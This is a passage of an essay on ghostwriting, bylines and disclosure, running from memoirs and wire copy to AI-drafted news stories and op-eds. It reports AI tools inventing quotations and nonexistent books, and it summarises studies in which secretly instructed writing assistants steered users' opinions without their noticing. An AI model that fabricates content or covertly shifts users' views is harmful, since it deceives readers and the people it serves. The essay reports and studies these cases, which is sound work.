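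In July 2016, days before Trump accepted the Republican nomination for president, Schwartz said publicly that he had made Trump seem far more appealing than he was, and had done it for the money. He was free to speak because he had signed no confidentiality agreement. Schwartz said in NPR's *Art of the Deal Ghostwriter on Why Trump Should Not Be President* (2016) that Trump later made people who worked with him sign strict ones, but that in 1985 "he hadn't thought of it yet".

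Trump's company lawyer, Jason Greenblatt, demanded all of Schwartz's royalties and his half of the advance. Schwartz had said he suspected the book was full of falsehoods supplied by Trump. Greenblatt replied that their agreement had let Schwartz make any change he thought necessary for accuracy, as the ABA Journal's *'Art of the Deal' author gets letter from Trump lawyer* reports. That is a fair point against Schwartz, who took several million dollars from a book he came to distrust. Greenblatt also accused him of breaching the publishing agreement. In a reply quoted by Above the Law, Schwartz's lawyer, Elizabeth McNamara, called this accusation nonsensical, refused to return anything, and noted that Greenblatt had not disputed who wrote the book.

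### Who corrected Kristi Noem's memoir

Kristi Noem, then governor of South Dakota and a possible running mate for Trump, was due to publish *No Going Back* on 7 May 2024. In advance copies she recalled meeting the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, during her time in Congress, and wrote that she was "sure he underestimated me". On 2 May a local newspaper, the Dakota Scout, reported that it had found no sign of such a meeting in congressional travel documents or from outside sources.

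Noem's spokesman, Ian Fury, told the paper that the publisher would fix "conflated world leaders' names" (Goss, 2024, *Tall tale about little dictator forces amendments to Noem's book*). He then told other outlets that the book had "two small errors" and that "the ghostwriter and editor" had been informed. Goss and Ellis took this as blaming them (2024, *Gov. Kristi Noem blames ghostwriter, editor for 'small errors' in upcoming book*). Fury also said that Kim's name had wrongly appeared in a list of leaders. That is hard to reconcile with the passage, which described Kim's opinion of Noem and joked that being a children's pastor had prepared her for "little tyrants".

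On CBS on 5 May, Noem said that the anecdote shouldn't have been in the book, but she wouldn't say whether she had met Kim (Moench, 2024, *The Kristi Noem and Kim Jong Un Controversy, Explained*). The publisher, Center Street, announced the same day that it was removing the passage "at the request of Governor Noem", NK News reported. It would change ebooks and audiobooks as soon as possible, but printed copies only when it reprinted the book. Crowley (2024), in *South Dakota Gov. Kristi Noem’s new book contains 3 questionable anecdotes*, found that the passage was gone from the Kindle edition by publication day. The correction came after reporters found the error, and printed copies already in the shops still had the story.

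The ghostwriter and the editor could have checked the travel records too, but they would reasonably have assumed that Noem knew whom she had met. She also had several chances to catch the mistake, and Business Insider reported that she even recorded the story for the audiobook. Josh Bernoff argued in *The lesson of Kristi Noem* that nobody should blame a ghostwriter for factual errors. That goes a little far, since a ghostwriter can get a date wrong or invent a scene, but it holds for a signatory's own memories.

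### Why a hidden writer matters less when someone can talk

A named author can't be certain that the ghostwriter will stay quiet, which gives the author some reason not to lie, though usually a weak one. Sorensen admitted his role 52 years after the book came out and 45 years after Kennedy's death. Feinman Todd published her account after 21 years. Schwartz spoke before the 2016 election, but voters had to weigh his word against Trump's, and Trump won. Money and loyalty can keep a ghostwriter silent as effectively as a contract, and Sorensen even signed a sworn statement denying that he was the author.

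Signatories also find it hard to disown a book after publication. The basketball player Charles Barkley complained in 1991 that his own autobiography misquoted him, and people have treated the complaint as a joke ever since. Noem's office mentioned the ghostwriter, but interviewers kept questioning Noem. Greenblatt's letter attributed the success of *The Art of the Deal* to Trump's inspiration and hard work, and a signatory who takes that much credit can't easily blame his collaborator for the falsehoods.

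### Why scholarly journals forbid it

Scholarly publishing is much stricter. Many medical journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, under which an author must have contributed substantially to the research, drafted or critically revised the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. Someone who only helped with the writing belongs in the acknowledgements. The World Association of Medical Editors calls it dishonest to leave out a person who contributed substantially to the writing. (US federal rules define research misconduct more narrowly, as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so ghost authorship is mostly a matter for journals and universities.)

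Journals have good reasons for opposing undisclosed ghostwriting. In 2009, US court documents revealed that the drug company Wyeth had paid a medical writing firm to help produce papers on hormone therapy that academics then signed. The papers stressed the benefits and played down the risks. Doctors who read them thought they were getting an independent expert's judgement, but the manufacturer had helped to shape it. Readers of Kristi Noem's memoir can allow for self-promotion because they expect it, whereas doctors can't allow for a sponsor whose role is hidden.

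Researchers also win jobs and grants partly through their publications, so a false author line can help someone win a post over a person who did the work. A professor who has never seen the data can't answer questions about it. Hiding the role of professional medical writers is the offence, and many papers still use them openly, with their names and funding in the acknowledgements.

*Profiles in Courage* falls between the two kinds of publishing, since it was a popular book of history and Kennedy was not reporting his own experiences. Under the medical journals' rules, Sorensen would probably have qualified as an author, and so might Jules Davids, a history professor who also researched and drafted parts of the book.

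### An AI ghostwriter

Of the four conditions for tolerating a hidden writer, adoption applies best to AI drafting. A warranty concerns what the book says, so a memoirist who promises that her facts are true or properly researched has broken that promise if a chatbot invents a meeting and she did nothing to check it. She may be worse off than the mayor, because she has no human ghostwriter to share the cost. Her promise that she owns the copyright could also be a problem. A ghostwriter can sign his rights over to her, but US courts have held that copyright requires a human author, so she may not own any copyright in passages that software wrote alone.

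Some readers know that "with" before a second name on a memoir's cover usually means a ghostwriter helped, but publishers have no equally familiar phrase for a book that a language model drafted. A saved chat could quickly settle the kind of authorship dispute that historians have had for decades over Kennedy's *Profiles in Courage*, but a memoirist has no reason to keep a chat that embarrasses her.

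Using AI to draft a memoir removes a potential witness to its subject. Schwartz could describe Trump's attention span because he had spent months in the office watching him. Thirty years later, his conscience led him to speak out, and Trump's lawyers wrote to him. A chatbot that turned dictated notes into a memoir would have had neither the firsthand observations nor the conscience that led Schwartz to share them.

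A ghostwriter may also use AI without telling the memoirist. The Australian Society of Authors planned to add generative AI clauses to its model agreement for joint authors. A memoirist would have good reason to want such a clause, because she, not the ghostwriter, has promised the publisher that the facts are sound.

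## Wire copy, rewrite desks and what a byline claims

Wire copy is text that newspapers receive from news agencies, named after the telegraph wires that once carried it. A daily newspaper prints it within hours of receiving it, whereas a book publisher has months to question a memoirist about her facts. The newspaper's editors have usually never met the people who wrote it.

Suppose a warehouse burns down in Ohio. A reporter for the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, writes 600 words, and an AP editor checks and tightens them. AP then sends the story to the papers that subscribe. An editor in Oregon has space for 200 words, so she cuts the story from the bottom up, writes a headline and prints it without phoning anyone in Ohio. The printed story opens with the dateline, which gives the place the report comes from, followed by "(AP)". If the story names the wrong owner of the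 warehouse, AP sends a correction and she prints that too.

A wire service's initials on a story are a credit line, from which readers can tell that the newspaper's own staff did not write it. When the journalism institute Poynter (2003) asked editors about their rules, it learned that the Chicago Tribune's stylebook required a credit line on every wire story, whether or not the story also named a reporter. The Tribune ran stories assembled from several agencies under "From Tribune News Services". Gannett News Service sometimes sent out copy with no reporter's name.

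An agency's name can replace a writer's because the agency does most of what readers need a named writer for. It takes complaints, issues corrections, and loses subscribers if it gets too much wrong. Several people in different cities may also have worked on one report, and any one of their names would mean little to a distant reader. AP limits what can go out under its initials. AP's *Telling the Story* forbids staff to publish a press release in its original form and requires them to judge the release's credibility and add information from other sources. AP's (2024) news principles require a reporter's byline on any story that uses anonymous sources, presumably so that readers who can't identify the source can at least identify the reporter.

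Readers may understand these labels less well than editors assume. Skip Foster, who edited the Shelby Star in North Carolina, told Poynter that many readers would have trouble saying what a dateline is.

### The wire service defence

Libel law usually treats someone who repeats a false accusation as if he had made it, even when he names his source. This was a legal risk for newspapers that depended on news agencies. In the early days of electric lighting, hundreds of them printed an agency story accusing a Pennsylvania businessman, Tyndale Palmer, of pocketing most of the price of a patent he had sold in Brazil. The story was false, and Palmer sued newspaper publishers for libel.

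In the summer of 1930 the Tampa Morning Tribune printed two agency dispatches from Washington about a congressman charged with possessing whiskey during Prohibition. They wrongly reported that prosecutors had also charged his secretary, whom the second dispatch named as John Layne. Layne sued the paper for $15,000. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Florida Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in February 1933.

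Chief Justice Davis, in *Layne v. Tribune Co* (1933), explained that the law punishes people who repeat a libel because it presumes that they endorse it and make it their own. This is adoption, as when a president takes on a speechwriter's text. Davis thought the presumption made no sense for agency news, because everyone knows that a local paper is only passing on what others wrote. He compared the paper to a "screen" that reflects dispatches without any authorship of its own. He also reasoned that no paper could check every agency item itself and still print the news promptly.

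Other states later adopted the rule, which lawyers call the wire service defence. In the Florida version, a paper is protected if:

1. neither the paper nor anyone working for it wrote the dispatch;
2. the dispatch came from a generally recognised, reliable news agency;
3. nothing in the dispatch suggested that it needed checking first;
4. the paper was not reckless or careless in printing it.

Even then, someone who can prove a specific loss may still sue.

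The wire service defence lets a paper rely on the agency's checking, so it no longer applies once the paper has reason to doubt that the agency checked. An editor can print a dispatch reporting the arrest of a banker in a distant city. But if the headline names one banker and the text names another, she has to ring the agency before printing the story.

Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot to summarise some court filings, and the summary wrongly lists a witness among the accused. The paper prints it and the witness sues. The defence would probably fail on the first element, because the reporter works for the paper and produced the text for it. The paper could reply that its reporter wrote none of the words, just as nobody in Tampa wrote the dispatch about Layne. But Davis relied on the agency having already published the story and on readers recognising it as agency news. The chatbot's summary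 has not been published before, and if the paper doesn't disclose where it came from, readers will assume that the paper's staff wrote it.

The paper would also have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a reliable source of news. That argument may get stronger as chatbots improve, but their makers still advise users to check the answers. A paper that ignored this advice and printed a criminal charge against a named person would look careless.

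A paper that prints one of AP's own automated stories can probably rely on the defence, even though software composed the sentences, because AP has published the story and will correct it. AP itself cannot rely on the defence, because the story originated there.

### Rick Bragg's oystermen

Bob Steele, an ethics specialist at Poynter, summed up the message of a byline as "Believe this information because my name is on it." But a reporter can earn a byline by gathering the facts or by writing the sentences, and in 2003 the New York Times had to decide which mattered more.

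On 15 June 2002 The Times published an article about oystermen on Florida's Gulf Coast under Rick Bragg's byline, datelined Apalachicola. The following spring a reader questioned where the reporting had taken place. The Times reviewed the article and published an editors' note on 23 May 2003, which Sullivan reprinted in *Howell's Soft-Shoe Shuffle* (2003). Bragg had written the article and visited the town briefly, but a freelance journalist, J. Wes Yoder, had done the interviewing there. The editors concluded that Yoder should have shared the byline.

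Yoder was a recent graduate who had volunteered as Bragg's intern. He spent four days in Apalachicola and came back with such good material that Bragg narrowed a broader story to fit it, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Suspended reporter NY Times suffering torturous atmosphere* (2003). A Times spokeswoman said readers of such a vivid story "logically infer that the bylined correspondent has heard the voices". Bragg answered that the paper used freelancers this way all the time and hardly ever gave them a byline. His colleague David Firestone disagreed, saying national reporters might use a freelancer for tips or breaking news but never for a descriptive feature.

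The Times reportedly suspended Bragg for two weeks, and he resigned within days. His timing was unlucky, because another Times reporter, Jayson Blair, had resigned on 1 May, and the paper had found fraud, plagiarism or errors in 36 of 73 articles Blair wrote over about six months. Other papers also grew stricter. Miami New Times reported that the Miami Herald's managing editor told staff in May to credit anyone who contributed substantively to a story.

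The Times's written rule on datelines required the bylined writer to "provide the bulk of the information", either as finished copy or as "notes used faithfully in a rewrite" (quoted in AP, *Times suspends Pulitzer Prize-winning reporter Rick Bragg*, 2003). A reporter could therefore keep the byline and the dateline without writing any of the published story. Bragg wrote the whole article, but most of what he described came from someone else's notes, so he broke the rule.

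### Journatic's invented reporters

Journatic, a company founded by Brian Timpone in 2006, produced local news cheaply for newspapers that had cut their staff. Timpone told Columbia Journalism Review's *Journatic busted for using fake bylines* (2012) that its 140 workers in the Philippines retyped police reports and gathered data, and that American freelancers and staff assembled the stories. A Filipino worker told the radio programme This American Life that he had written whole stories. In April 2012 the Chicago Tribune invested in Journatic, hired it to produce the paper's suburban editions and cut about 20 local jobs.

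On This American Life at the end of June, Ryan Smith, a Journatic freelancer paid $10 an hour, described false bylines on the company's work. Newspapers then searched their archives. The San Francisco Chronicle found 32 articles by one writer under the name Jake Barnes, also the name of the journalist who narrates Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*. The Houston Chronicle had published more than 350 stories with fictitious bylines (Beaujon, 2013).

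Timpone maintained that only BlockShopper, a sister site covering property sales, had used aliases. He told Poynter (2012) that it used them because Google News required a byline and because he wanted to protect "some $12 an hour copywriter" from harassment, after homeowners who disliked the coverage had brought in lawyers. Protecting a poorly paid worker is reasonable, but unsigned stories under the company's name would have done that too, and they would have sent homeowners' genuine complaints to Timpone rather than to someone who didn't exist.

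Two weeks after the broadcast, a father in Deerfield, Illinois, read a Tribune story about his son, a high school pitcher, and realised that nobody from the paper had interviewed the boy. The writer, Luke Campbell, had taken one quotation from a rival paper and made up another. When Journatic's editorial head, Mike Fourcher, asked for evidence of an interview, Campbell said he deleted his notes every week (Poynter, 2012), but Fourcher didn't believe him.

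Journatic stopped using Campbell, and Fourcher resigned the next day, though the company claimed it had been about to fire him. The Tribune suspended its contract, the Chicago Sun-Times and the publisher GateHouse ended theirs, and Journatic laid off some of its staff in August. In December the Tribune brought Journatic back, but only for listings such as village meetings and sports scores, which the paper's own copy editors would check.

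### Stories that software wrote

In July 2014 AP began to publish company earnings reports written by software from Automated Insights. Its reporters had produced about 300 of these each quarter by hand, and AP expected the software to produce up to 4,400, according to Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*. The software could invent little, because AP and Automated Insights designed the structure of the stories in advance and the figures came from a data company, Zacks Investment Research. An AP (2026) story on the car parts retailer AutoZone compares earnings of $27.63 a share with analysts' average forecast of $27.10, so the results "exceeded" expectations. Revenue of $4.27 billion was below the forecast of $4.31 billion, so it "fell short".

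From the start, AP disclosed the automation by ending each story with a line that Automated Insights had generated it automatically from Zacks data (Beaujon, 2014). The AutoZone story still has nearly the same line, without the word "automatically". At first, people checked every story before publication, but AP planned to move to spot checks. Philana Patterson, the editor in charge, said in White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* that the automated stories had far fewer errors than the ones reporters had written. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong numbers entered at the beginning.

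In July 2015 AP reported that Netflix had earned 6 cents a share, short of a forecast of 32 cents. Netflix had recently split each share into seven, and the AP story used a forecast for the old shares. The correct forecast was about 4 cents, which Netflix had beaten. The Los Angeles Times and CNBC carried the mistake, according to Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*. Lou Ferrara, an AP executive, said that he didn't yet know the cause and that a software error would be "no different than when a human makes an error". He was right about accountability, since AP corrected the story as it would have corrected a reporter's, but many reporters would have found a shortfall of more than 80 per cent odd enough to check.

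CNET, a technology news site, began publishing AI-written explanations of personal finance in November 2022 under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Zeus News' *CNET has used an AI to write financial explainers nearly 75 times* (2023) reported that readers had to click the byline to find a note that "automation technology" had generated the article. CNET also said there that an editor had "thoroughly edited and fact-checked" it. After outsiders noticed in January 2023, CNET audited the articles and corrected 41 of 77. According to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*, some articles contained phrases that were "not entirely original", and CNET said that either the editor hadn't used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed them. CNET paused the tool and changed the byline to "CNET Money".

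The CNET note described the software accurately, but readers were relying on what it said about the editing, which was unreliable. An AP earnings story contains only a few figures that could be wrong, so occasional checks may be enough. An AI tool that composes freely can make an error in any sentence, so an editor has to check them all.

In November 2023 Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated's website had published product reviews under the names of writers who did not exist. One of them, "Drew Ortiz", had a biography about growing up in a farmhouse and a portrait that was for sale on a site selling AI-generated faces. The publisher, the Arena Group, said that a contractor, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews and assured it that people wrote and edited them all. The authors were invented, but whether AI wrote the reviews remained in dispute.

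According to AIPressRoom, a disclaimer on the pages said that a third party had created the content and that Sports Illustrated's editorial staff "are not involved". This may have been true, but it left readers with an invented author and a magazine that had already disclaimed responsibility. PBS reported in *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors* that Arena ended the partnership. The magazine's staff, who had written none of the reviews, had to defend their reputations and signed a protest as "The Humans of the SI Union".

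Invented writers have also fooled editors. Tobitt reports that the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by one and became suspicious only when an invoice arrived in a different name. Wired had caught the supposed freelancer Margaux Blanchard in the same way the year before.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that recommended books that did not exist. The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026) reports that the list also quoted fake experts. A freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had compiled it with AI for King Features, a company that sells ready-made features to newspapers. He admitted he had not checked what the AI produced. Nobody in the Sun-Times newsroom had reviewed the section, which carried no notice to readers that AI had helped write it. Both newspapers apologised,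 and King Features stopped working with Buscaglia.

The Sun-Times treated a summer supplement like an AP dispatch, trusting that its supplier had checked it. But the supplement's reading list was full of warning signs. It was not urgent news, and an editor who searched for a few of the titles would have found the problem in minutes. If one of the invented quotations had libelled a real person, the wire service defence would have been hard to use.

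### The Plain Dealer's rewrite desk

For much of the twentieth century, many American newspapers split the work on a story between two people. A reporter at a fire or a courthouse phoned the office and dictated what he had seen and heard. A rewrite man asked him questions and wrote the story against a deadline, often without a credit. When only the reporter's name appeared, readers who assumed he had written the story were mistaken, though he had been at the scene.

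In October 2025 Chris Quinn, editor of the Cleveland Plain Dealer and its website, Cleveland.com, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" to revive the rewrite desk, with a language model doing the writing. The newsroom had shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. He hired Joshua Newman, who started in January 2026.

Reporters type up their notes and quotations and send them to Newman. He prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT to write a draft, reviews it, and returns it to the reporter for a final check. The paper uses the system mostly for short, simple stories from three suburban counties. One reporter, Hannah Drown, sent in her notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers and got back a 600-word article. She told the Post that she still outlines the story and decides what the news is.

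Quinn argues that the desk gives each reporter an extra day a week to meet people. Leila Atassi, who oversees it, told Columbia Journalism Review (*In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News*, 2026) that output had not risen and that Drown had spent the time at farmers' kitchen tables, listening to people worried about a land deal. Atassi acknowledged that the AI sometimes makes things up, mostly quotations, but said the checks had caught every error before publication. These are the managers' own claims. Quinn also told the Post that the suburban reporters now have to file four stories a day, which leaves less time for visits like Drown's than Atassi's example suggests.

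Four current and former journalists at the paper told the Post anonymously that its reliance on AI was damaging quality and morale. One said that the AI stories had minimal guardrails, which Quinn denied. Others worried that young reporters would not learn to write. That would eventually weaken the checking too, since people who have written few stories will probably be worse at spotting a bad draft. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, objected that AI struggles to judge which part of a story matters most to a community. Drown's outlines partly address his objection, if other reporters write theirs as carefully.

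Accounts differ on what readers are told about the use of AI. The Post describes articles that list the reporter beside "Advance Local Express Desk" in the byline and end with a note that AI tools helped produce them. CJR reports that the desk shares the byline only when the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release, and that otherwise the reporter's name appears alone. Quinn sees no need for more disclosure, telling CJR that "we never did disclosures" about Microsoft Excel.

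Excel is a poor comparison for AI because a spreadsheet doesn't invent quotations. Quinn's comparison to the old rewrite desk is better, since its writers often got no credit either. The Times's 2003 rule also supports him, because it lets a reporter who supplies the notes keep the byline if the rewrite is faithful. But Quinn has not disclosed AI use consistently. Poynter found that his paper later published AI videos, including one of a talking building, without telling viewers how it had made them.

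### Wire copy and the four conditions

Under *Layne*, a paper that prints an agency dispatch does not make the words its own, but the adoption condition is still met because the agency has already adopted them. Nobody has adopted an AI draft when it reaches the newsroom, so someone there must adopt it. In Cleveland that is the reporter who makes the final check, although a reporter with four stories to file may not read each one closely. For the summer reading list, the Sun-Times relied on King Features, which relied on Buscaglia, who relied on the software.

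Readers can understand "(AP)" without knowing much about news agencies, because the initials name an organisation they can look up and complain to. "Advance Local Express Desk" looks like an agency credit, but Advance Local is the Plain Dealer's parent company, and nobody could guess from the name that the desk uses AI. A reporter's name alone is even less informative.

A news agency's editors can hold a story back or answer questions about it. On the AI rewrite desk, Newman can ask a reporter whether the mayor said "will" or "may". The software may treat the two words as interchangeable, so the safeguard depends on the paper continuing to employ someone like him. Quinn has suggested giving the job to reporters straight out of college, who would learn a lot from it but would be less likely to notice a mistake or challenge an experienced colleague.

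The Plain Dealer's rewrite desk should leave better records than phoned-in reporting did. Reporters send their notes in writing, so if the paper keeps them, an editor can compare every published quotation with the original. Campbell had no notes. But readers can't see the Plain Dealer's notes, and somebody still has to give the editor a reason to look. The Times reviewed Bragg's article because a reader wrote in, and the Tribune discovered Campbell's fabrication because a father knew that nobody had called.

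## Op-eds by public figures, written by aides or by AI

Readers of a news story expect the reporter named in the byline to have gathered the facts. The byline on an op-ed shows whose opinion it is, and newspapers have long accepted that a politician or executive need not write the piece personally.

In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, the media critic Dan Kennedy describes how op-eds by public figures are usually written. An employee or outside consultant talks to the signatory and writes the piece, and the signatory has final approval. The writer is often a junior staffer or a public relations firm, according to Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026), and nobody has to disclose it. For example, the head of a hospital chain who opposes a new state tax might talk to her communications director for half an hour, change two sentences of the director's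 800-word draft and approve the rest. The director would then email it to a newspaper's opinion editor, who would shorten it, query a figure and print it under the executive's name.

An editor who receives the column by email from a press office probably realises that the executive had help. He may not know how much, and readers of the published column can't tell. A politician at least has to deliver a speech, whereas an executive can sign an op-ed that she has barely skimmed, and nobody will question her about it unless it causes a fuss.

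The New York Times introduced its op-ed page more than fifty years ago to give various members of the community a voice, according to the media historian Michael Socolow, whom Kennedy cites. Prominent people get much of the space anyway. The columnist Elizabeth Spiers complains in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed* that newspapers often publish powerful people simply because they are powerful, however banal their views.

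### The Druckenmiller column

On 24 August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak", an op-ed by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. The US Treasury had been buying back its long-dated bonds to hold down yields, the returns investors demand for lending to the government. Druckenmiller thought the Treasury should let the market set prices. "Governments defending prices against fundamentals always lose," he wrote.

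He could speak from experience. In 1992 he ran a bet of roughly $10 billion against the pound for George Soros's fund, which made about $1 billion in one day when the British government gave up defending the currency (Fortune, 2026). Scott Bessent, now the treasury secretary, was a young member of the same team, and the column criticised his policy.

Some readers thought the prose sounded like a chatbot's and picked out sentences such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management." The economist Claudia Sahm posted a result from the AI detector Pangram, which labelled the whole text as AI. According to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*, she called Druckenmiller's use of AI "the sickest burn of 2026" because he hadn't even wasted his own time explaining why Bessent was wrong.

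NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* quotes his reply to a reporter who asked about the op-ed: "Of course I used AI." He said he now wrote everything with it, for the same reason that he used a calculator for maths. He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He couldn't see why this was relevant, saying, "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

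Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's editorial page, defended Druckenmiller in a statement that day. Gigot said the paper considers whether a contributor's piece reflects an original argument and whether the contributor has "the standing and credibility to make it". He added that nobody could doubt the column was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". Scott Nover (2026) reports in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the Journal did not tell readers about the AI when it published the column and added no note after Druckenmiller's admission. A spokeswoman told Nover that the newsroom follows different standards from the editorial page.

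Gigot went further in a column later that week, dismissing his critics as "media hall monitors" and writing that Druckenmiller's sin had been to admit using AI. Brett LoGiurato (2026) reported in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that by Friday some of the Journal's newsroom staff and its union were raising concerns about the precedent. They had reason to care, even though they don't run the opinion section, because many readers probably don't know that it and the newsroom have separate rules.

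### Gigot's argument

Gigot's statement and column, which Chris Roush (2026), in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, quotes at length, come to roughly this:

1. A newspaper publishes outside contributors for their arguments. Most of them aren't professional writers.
2. A contributor's piece is therefore acceptable if the argument is his own and he has the standing to make it.
3. Druckenmiller formed his views on the bond market over decades, and the Journal's editors have known him for years.
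4. Politicians and chief executives already employ speechwriters or hire Washington writing firms, and having AI "streamline an essay" is not very different.
5. The Journal was therefore right to publish the column and has no reason to disavow it.

Gigot has a stricter rule for the Journal's own staff, who may not let AI draft a column or an editorial. He argues that younger writers need to learn their trade, and that half the fun of reading the columnist Holman Jenkins is following his idiosyncratic style. Both reasons support a separate rule for staff columnists, who are paid partly for their prose. His other reason, that readers need to know the Journal's writers aren't "subcontracting our ideas or prose" to a machine, is harder to limit to staff. Druckenmiller's readers might also have wanted to know whether he had done so, and the Journal didn't tell them that he was writing under a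 different rule.

Spiers disputes the third premise. She thinks Druckenmiller was repeating Wall Street's consensus, and that the column was interesting only because he had been Bessent's mentor. But Gigot seems to use "original" to mean that the argument came from its author, whether or not anyone had made it before. Spiers also says that op-ed readers want to know what Druckenmiller thinks, which is nearly Gigot's own view. Her better objection is that people work out an argument by writing it, so someone who delegates the writing also delegates some of the thinking. This objection also applies to human ghostwriters, although an aide who interviews the boss first at least makes him talk the argument through.

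Druckenmiller's comparison of AI to a calculator isn't very convincing. *Slippery Slop*, in Columbia Journalism Review, argues that a calculator performs a discrete task and can't choose the assumptions of a financial model, whereas a chatbot makes choices of that kind when it writes an essay. The article doesn't blame Druckenmiller, who probably assumed that an editor would have objected if using AI was a problem.

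Most of the public argument was about whether using AI is like hiring a writer. The podcast host Joe Weisenthal pointed out that "some underling" had written many famous people's op-eds without much controversy, and thought the only question worth asking was whether the writing was good. The investor Jason Calacanis wanted public figures to disclose AI use in the first sentence.

Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter on journalism, accepted the comparison in "Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing". In the passage that Kennedy quotes, Tofel says that readers probably understand roughly how a chief executive's op-ed gets written, so disclosure matters less there than elsewhere, even when AI writes it. But he says editors should know "who or what has done the writing" and make sure that the signatory stands behind every word.

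The Journal falls short of that standard even for its older columns. Gigot wrote that he "suspect[s]" Druckenmiller's human staff helped with earlier pieces, so he was guessing about work his own page had published. He also doubts that editors should start asking. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that summarised his column, reports that he wondered whether papers would have to interrogate every contributor about how they had used a chatbot. Tofel's question is much simpler, and a contributor could answer it in one line of an email.

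Kennedy also accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He would require newspapers to disclose when a ghostwriter or AI wrote a chief executive's op-ed, partly out of fairness to readers and partly because disclosure would weaken the executive's case. He thinks it should, if the executive couldn't be bothered to write the piece. That second reason is doubtful, because a claim about bond yields is equally true whoever writes it, and some people who know a great deal write badly. Fairness alone justifies disclosure, for Druckenmiller's earlier columns as well as this one.

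Socolow told Columbia Journalism Review that the Journal was devaluing its whole opinion section "by making it fungible", turning columns into an industrial product with no need for a human. If a chatbot can write a competent column on bond buybacks for anybody, only the byline distinguishes one such column from another. Gigot's test also depends on who the author is, since he could vouch for Druckenmiller's opinion only because he had known him for years. He couldn't do that for a stranger, whose writing may be the best evidence an editor has of what she thinks.

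Erica Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire*, argues that the public already applies a double standard. Two of her examples, Alex Preston and Steven Rosenbaum, aren't quite comparable because their work contained copied or false material. Her stronger examples are the novelists Mia Ballard and Jerry Falade, who lost book deals over accusations alone. Dhawan wants every published piece to come with an account of what AI did. The comparison with hired writers defends people without money better than it defends Druckenmiller, who could have paid someone to write his column.

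### Whether the opinion is still the author's

An AI-drafted op-ed might not give its signer's genuine opinion, either because the software changed the signer's mind or because its wording gives readers a different impression of what the signer thinks. Researchers have tested for both effects.

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. Everyone else saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which appeared when they paused and could be accepted one word at a time. Hidden instructions made the model argue that social media was good for society in one group and bad in another. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with the biased assistant were twice as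 likely as unaided writers to write a paragraph that agreed with it. In a survey afterwards, they were also significantly more likely to say that they held the assistant's opinion.

The researchers had deliberately made the assistant strongly one-sided and chosen a subject on which they thought few people had entrenched views. Sterling Williams-Ceci and others, including some of the same team, then tried more contentious subjects, such as the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions. Their two experiments, with 2,582 participants, were published in Science Advances in March 2026. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* The average shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and it occurred even when people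 didn't accept the suggested text (Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*).

Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had moved. The researchers warned some of them about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American.

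Druckenmiller's point that he rejected many of the AI's suggestions is weaker than it sounds, since people in these experiments moved towards suggestions they had turned down. But his case differs from theirs, because he had bet on much the same view in 1992 and there is no sign that anyone had instructed his chatbot to take a side. The results are more worrying for a new legislator who has never thought about water rights, asks a chatbot for 700 words on the subject, and forms her opinion from what it writes.

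Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested whether AI-assisted text gives readers an accurate idea of what the writer thinks. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions. They scored their agreement with each one, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a new paragraph based on the score, the reasons or the original paragraph, and the participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

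The writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, usually slightly. They preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and about half of those times they said this was because it reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained about 18 points, while those near the top gained fewer than three. Giving the chatbot more to work with reduced the distortion. Across twenty of the ratings, the average change was 10.5 points when the chatbot had only the writer's score and 4.8 when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph.

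Most of the writers said they didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme. Yet when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that AI tends to do this, the group edited no more than the earlier writers had and liked the AI version just as much. Instructing the chatbot to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly help either.

The 4.5-point increase in extremity is small, and a senator's press secretary would probably read a draft more carefully than a study volunteer does. Even so, the study's writers would all pass Gigot's test, because they had formed the opinion, read the text, and were content to have it represent them. Readers still got a somewhat different idea of what they thought. A signatory's approval is good evidence that he will answer for a column, but weaker evidence that it conveys how strongly he holds his views.

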